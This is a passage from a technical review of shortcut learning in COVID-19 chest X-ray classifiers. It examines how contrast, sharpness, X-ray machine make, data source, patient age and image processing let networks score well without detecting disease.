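Equalisation can leave such differences in the lungs because it sets each pixel's brightness by its rank among all the pixels in the image. Suppose the lungs are the darkest 30% of a tightly framed radiograph. A pixel in the middle of that range is brighter than 15% of the image, so its new brightness is 38 on a scale from 0 to 255. If another hospital's picture of the same chest has a black border filling 20% of the image, the same pixel is brighter than 32% of the image, and its new brightness is 82. Masking the image afterwards hides the border but not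 its effect on the lungs. Equalisation also doesn't sharpen blurred edges.

### Networks trained to detect contrast and sharpness

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested for contrast and sharpness directly. They randomly split 46,894 normal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, into two equal groups. They changed the contrast of one group and trained networks to tell the groups apart, then did the same with sharpness. None of the images showed disease, so these "detectives" could learn only the change in contrast or sharpness.

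The team then tested each classifier twice on COVID-19 radiographs from Henry Ford Health, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and months. A classifier that reacted to COVID-19 itself would have separated the classes in the unaltered images, but the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. For the second test, the team altered the contrast or sharpness of one class. The AUC was 1.00 when they altered the positives and 0.00 when they altered the negatives, which is equally good separation in the opposite direction.

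The team ran the qualified detectives on four other COVID-19 datasets. They also trained one ordinary COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images. The table gives the AUCs, using the DenseNet-121 version of each detective.

| Dataset | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective | Classifier trained on COVIDx | Classifier trained on Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 (internal) | not reported |
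| Henry Ford | 0.56 | 0.48 | not reported | 0.78 (internal) |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BIMCV | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Both detectives separated the COVIDx classes well, although they had never trained on a COVID-19 image. This is better evidence than elimination that COVIDx contains usable differences in contrast and sharpness. It does not show whether the COVIDx classifier used those differences, but the classifier's poor results elsewhere are what one would expect if it had.

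Disease could account for some of the detectives' success on COVIDx, because haze lowers the contrast between lung and rib. The first exam makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because COVIDx negatives include many people with healthy chests, so its classes may differ more in visible disease than those among the hospital patients at Henry Ford. The detectives also worked on whole radiographs, so the experiment didn't measure how much of the signal was in the lungs, though a hospital's image processing normally affects them along with everything else.

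Zhang, Griner and colleagues call contrast and sharpness "intrinsic" shortcuts because cropping can't remove them. Doctors recognise pneumonia by changes in brightness and texture, which also vary between X-ray machines.

The team also compared real normal radiographs with ones generated from text by a program called RoentGen. The contrast detective's AUC was 0.05, which means it separated the two groups almost perfectly but ranked them in reverse. Generated images can therefore look convincing and still differ from real ones in contrast, which is another reason for caution when a classifier's prediction changes on a wholly redrawn radiograph.

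### The effect of the X-ray machine

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, used COVID-19 and normal radiographs from two hospitals in Cantabria, Spain, to measure how strongly the X-ray machine affects the values inside a network. Half the images in every subset were COVID-19 positive, so knowing the machine did not help to predict the label.

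A VGG16 network was trained on 300 images from one model of Fujifilm X-ray machine at the first hospital. At the second hospital, its AUC was lower than on the internal test by 0.098 on images from the same model of machine, 0.189 on images from a Carestream machine, and 0.335 on images from a General Electric machine, on which it performed at chance level.

The team blamed the last failure mainly on the response function, the rule by which a detector converts X-ray exposure into pixel values. This function is logarithmic in the Fujifilm and Carestream machines and linear in the General Electric one. But the General Electric machine also processes its images differently, so the experiment doesn't show how much either difference contributed to the failure.

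The researchers then used a clustering program to group images with similar values in the network's last convolutional layer. The program found three clusters, one for each make of machine. Fujifilm images from the two hospitals were mixed together, and COVID-19 images did not separate from normal ones. The result was the same when the researchers cropped the radiographs to their central part to exclude metal markers.

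This network was trained only on Fujifilm images, so its training didn't reward distinguishing between makes of X-ray equipment, yet the differences between makes dominated its internal values. If one make had supplied all the positive images and another all the negatives, a network could easily have used those differences to classify them. The crop kept the heart and spine as well as the lungs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference lay in lung tissue.

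### Identifying the source from segmented lungs

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, ran a test like Maguolo and Nanni's but kept the lungs and removed the rest of the image. Their networks had to identify whether each radiograph came from the Cohen collection, the RSNA challenge or a small group of other sources. F1 scores combine precision and sensitivity in one number from 0 to 1. The best average F1 score for Cohen and RSNA was 0.93 with whole images and 0.78 with segmented lungs.

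Much of the information about an image's source was therefore outside the lungs, but some remained inside. The F1 score for RSNA images was still 0.91, but 72% of the test images came from RSNA, so a program that labelled every image "RSNA" would have scored 0.84. The score of 0.65 for Cohen images is better evidence, because labelling every image "Cohen" would have scored only 0.37.

Teixeira and colleagues also acknowledge that a network could identify an image's source partly by recognising disease, because most of their COVID-19 images came from Cohen and nearly all the normal ones from RSNA.

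In *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022) largely avoided this problem by also testing source recognition among COVID-19 images alone. They passed radiographs through a DenseNet-121 pretrained on photographs and trained a simple statistical model on its output to identify each image's source. They did this first with whole images, then with images both masked to the lungs and equalised. For comparison, they gave the simple model only the number of pixels at each brightness. The table gives the AUCs.

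| Information used | Sources within COVIDx | Sources of COVID-19 images only |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images, network output | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Lungs only, equalised, network output | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Whole images, brightness counts | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Lungs only, equalised, brightness counts | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The 0.91 can't come from distinguishing infected from uninfected patients, although disease severity may have differed between sources. It also shows that masking and equalisation together did not remove all signs of the source. The brightness counts alone gave 0.75, perhaps partly because they still reveal how much of each picture is black, and therefore how large the lungs are. The network's output added information about texture and shape.

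As with Maguolo and Nanni's test, the AUCs make source identification look more accurate than it was. With five possible sources, the model for COVID-19 images identified the correct one 50% of the time on average across sources, compared with 20% for guessing.

In an earlier version of the study, published under the same title, Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) penalised a diagnostic network for keeping information about each image's source. With masked and equalised images and a network pretrained on radiographs, the penalty lowered the AUC for identifying the source from 0.85 to 0.53. The diagnostic AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 on COVIDx but rose from 0.65 to 0.71 on images from Chinese hospitals. The pattern was the same with a network pretrained on photographs. With COVID-Net, diagnostic performance fell on COVIDx and hardly changed on the Chinese hospital images.

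The score on the Chinese images rose, whereas a penalty that only destroyed useful information should have lowered both scores. This suggests that the networks had been identifying the source from the lungs and using it.

The shape of the organs can also reveal which collection a radiograph came from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 radiographs from each of four general collections (NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest). They converted all the images to the same size and file format, with the same average and spread of brightness. ResNet-50 identified the collection with an average F1 score of 0.99 when given only heart and lung tissue. The score was still 0.89 when they replaced each radiograph with thin white outlines of 14 anatomical structures on a black background.

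Those outlines contain no contrast, noise or lettering, but they may reflect differences in age, sex or posture between the collections, or mistakes that the segmentation program made more often on some images. Mask shape made no significant difference in Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues' test on PadChest. In a dataset with source confounding, however, it could help to predict COVID-19, so Dhont and colleagues' result doesn't have to depend on intensity.

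### Patient age and image processing

In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) used 655 radiographs of COVID-19 and 1,069 of other pneumonias from before the pandemic. Each class came from three collections, and no collection supplied both classes. They cropped each image to a box around the lungs to reduce the influence of dates, letters and arrows, but the box also contained much of the heart and spine.

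ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.997 when its training and test images came from the same six collections. The researchers found this suspicious because radiologists have trouble diagnosing COVID-19 from an X-ray. They then trained the network on one collection per class and tested it on collections that were not used in training.

| Positives and negatives in training | Familiar collections | Unfamiliar collections |
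|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany, and NIH, United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| BIMCV and PadChest, both from the Valencia region | 0.96 | 0.63 |

Ben Ahmed and colleagues concluded that their networks had probably relied on cues such as patient age or traces of image processing. They based the age explanation on other groups' datasets, in which the uninfected patients were children aged one to five and the infected patients were over 40 on average. Children have smaller rib cages, and the team cited evidence that CNNs can learn size. Cropping the images to the lungs would not remove this cue, because the ribs cross the lungs. But the team had avoided children's radiographs in its own data and did not test whether smaller age differences affected the results.

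The case for processing is somewhat stronger. Many early COVID-19 images were taken from PDFs of journal articles, and their size and contrast had been changed in unknown ways. The team avoided those too, but its six collections had still been prepared differently. The same group had prepared the two Valencian collections in the same way, and the network trained on them did better on unfamiliar images. This fits the idea that processing had been a cue, though the two experiments also differed in their patients, machines and test images. The published version, *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, acknowledges that there were too few data sources to settle the cause.

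The researchers also trained the network from the first row further on 80 positives from BIMCV and 80 negatives from CheXpert. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on other BIMCV positives, and from 12% to 94% on other CheXpert negatives. They suggest that the extra images helped the network ignore irrelevant features. But every new positive came from BIMCV and every new negative from CheXpert, so the network could have improved just as much by learning to tell the two collections apart. The researchers accept that they had not shown it used medically relevant features.

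### Shortcuts that nobody can see

Markers and text are the easiest shortcuts for a person to recognise, but removing them proves little about whether other misleading cues remain. Suppose every positive image in a dataset has a distinctive letter and is also slightly blurred. A network trained on whole images may use the letter, while one trained on only the lung fields may use the blur, and both would classify every internal test image correctly. The unchanged score would show that the letter was unnecessary, but not that either network had detected disease.

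Tartaglione and colleagues' networks used images of isolated lungs, so lettering at the edge of the film could not have caused the jump in AUC when the team added negatives from Guangzhou. Using only the lungs would also not remove the effect of any change in equipment between the older negatives and the positives in the data for MultiCOVID, the Barcelona system.

Saliency maps of lung-only networks also do little to show whether the networks relied on pathology or on misleading cues inside the lungs. Teixeira and colleagues combined the maps for all their test images and found that networks trained on whole radiographs often concentrated on the upper corners, where hospitals print annotations, while networks trained on segmented lungs concentrated on the lungs. They took this as a sign that segmentation made the networks more reliable. But everything outside the lungs had been blacked out,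 so the maps had little else to highlight. A network that recognised RSNA images by their texture would have produced maps that highlighted the same area.

The team offered a second test as evidence that its lung-only networks recognised COVID-19. It trained them on positives from Cohen and tested them on positives from two other collections, then did the reverse. The best F1 scores were 0.77 and 0.70. But RSNA supplied most of the negatives in both halves of the data. A program that recognised RSNA images and labelled everything else COVID-19 would have scored at least 0.84 on either half, so the networks could have reached their scores without detecting any disease.

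Zhang, Griner and colleagues found little difference in contrast or sharpness between BIMCV's positive and negative images, so those two cues are an unlikely source of the modest scores that networks achieved on BIMCV. This gives some reassurance about differences in contrast within the lungs, which the earlier experiment with boxes could not rule out.
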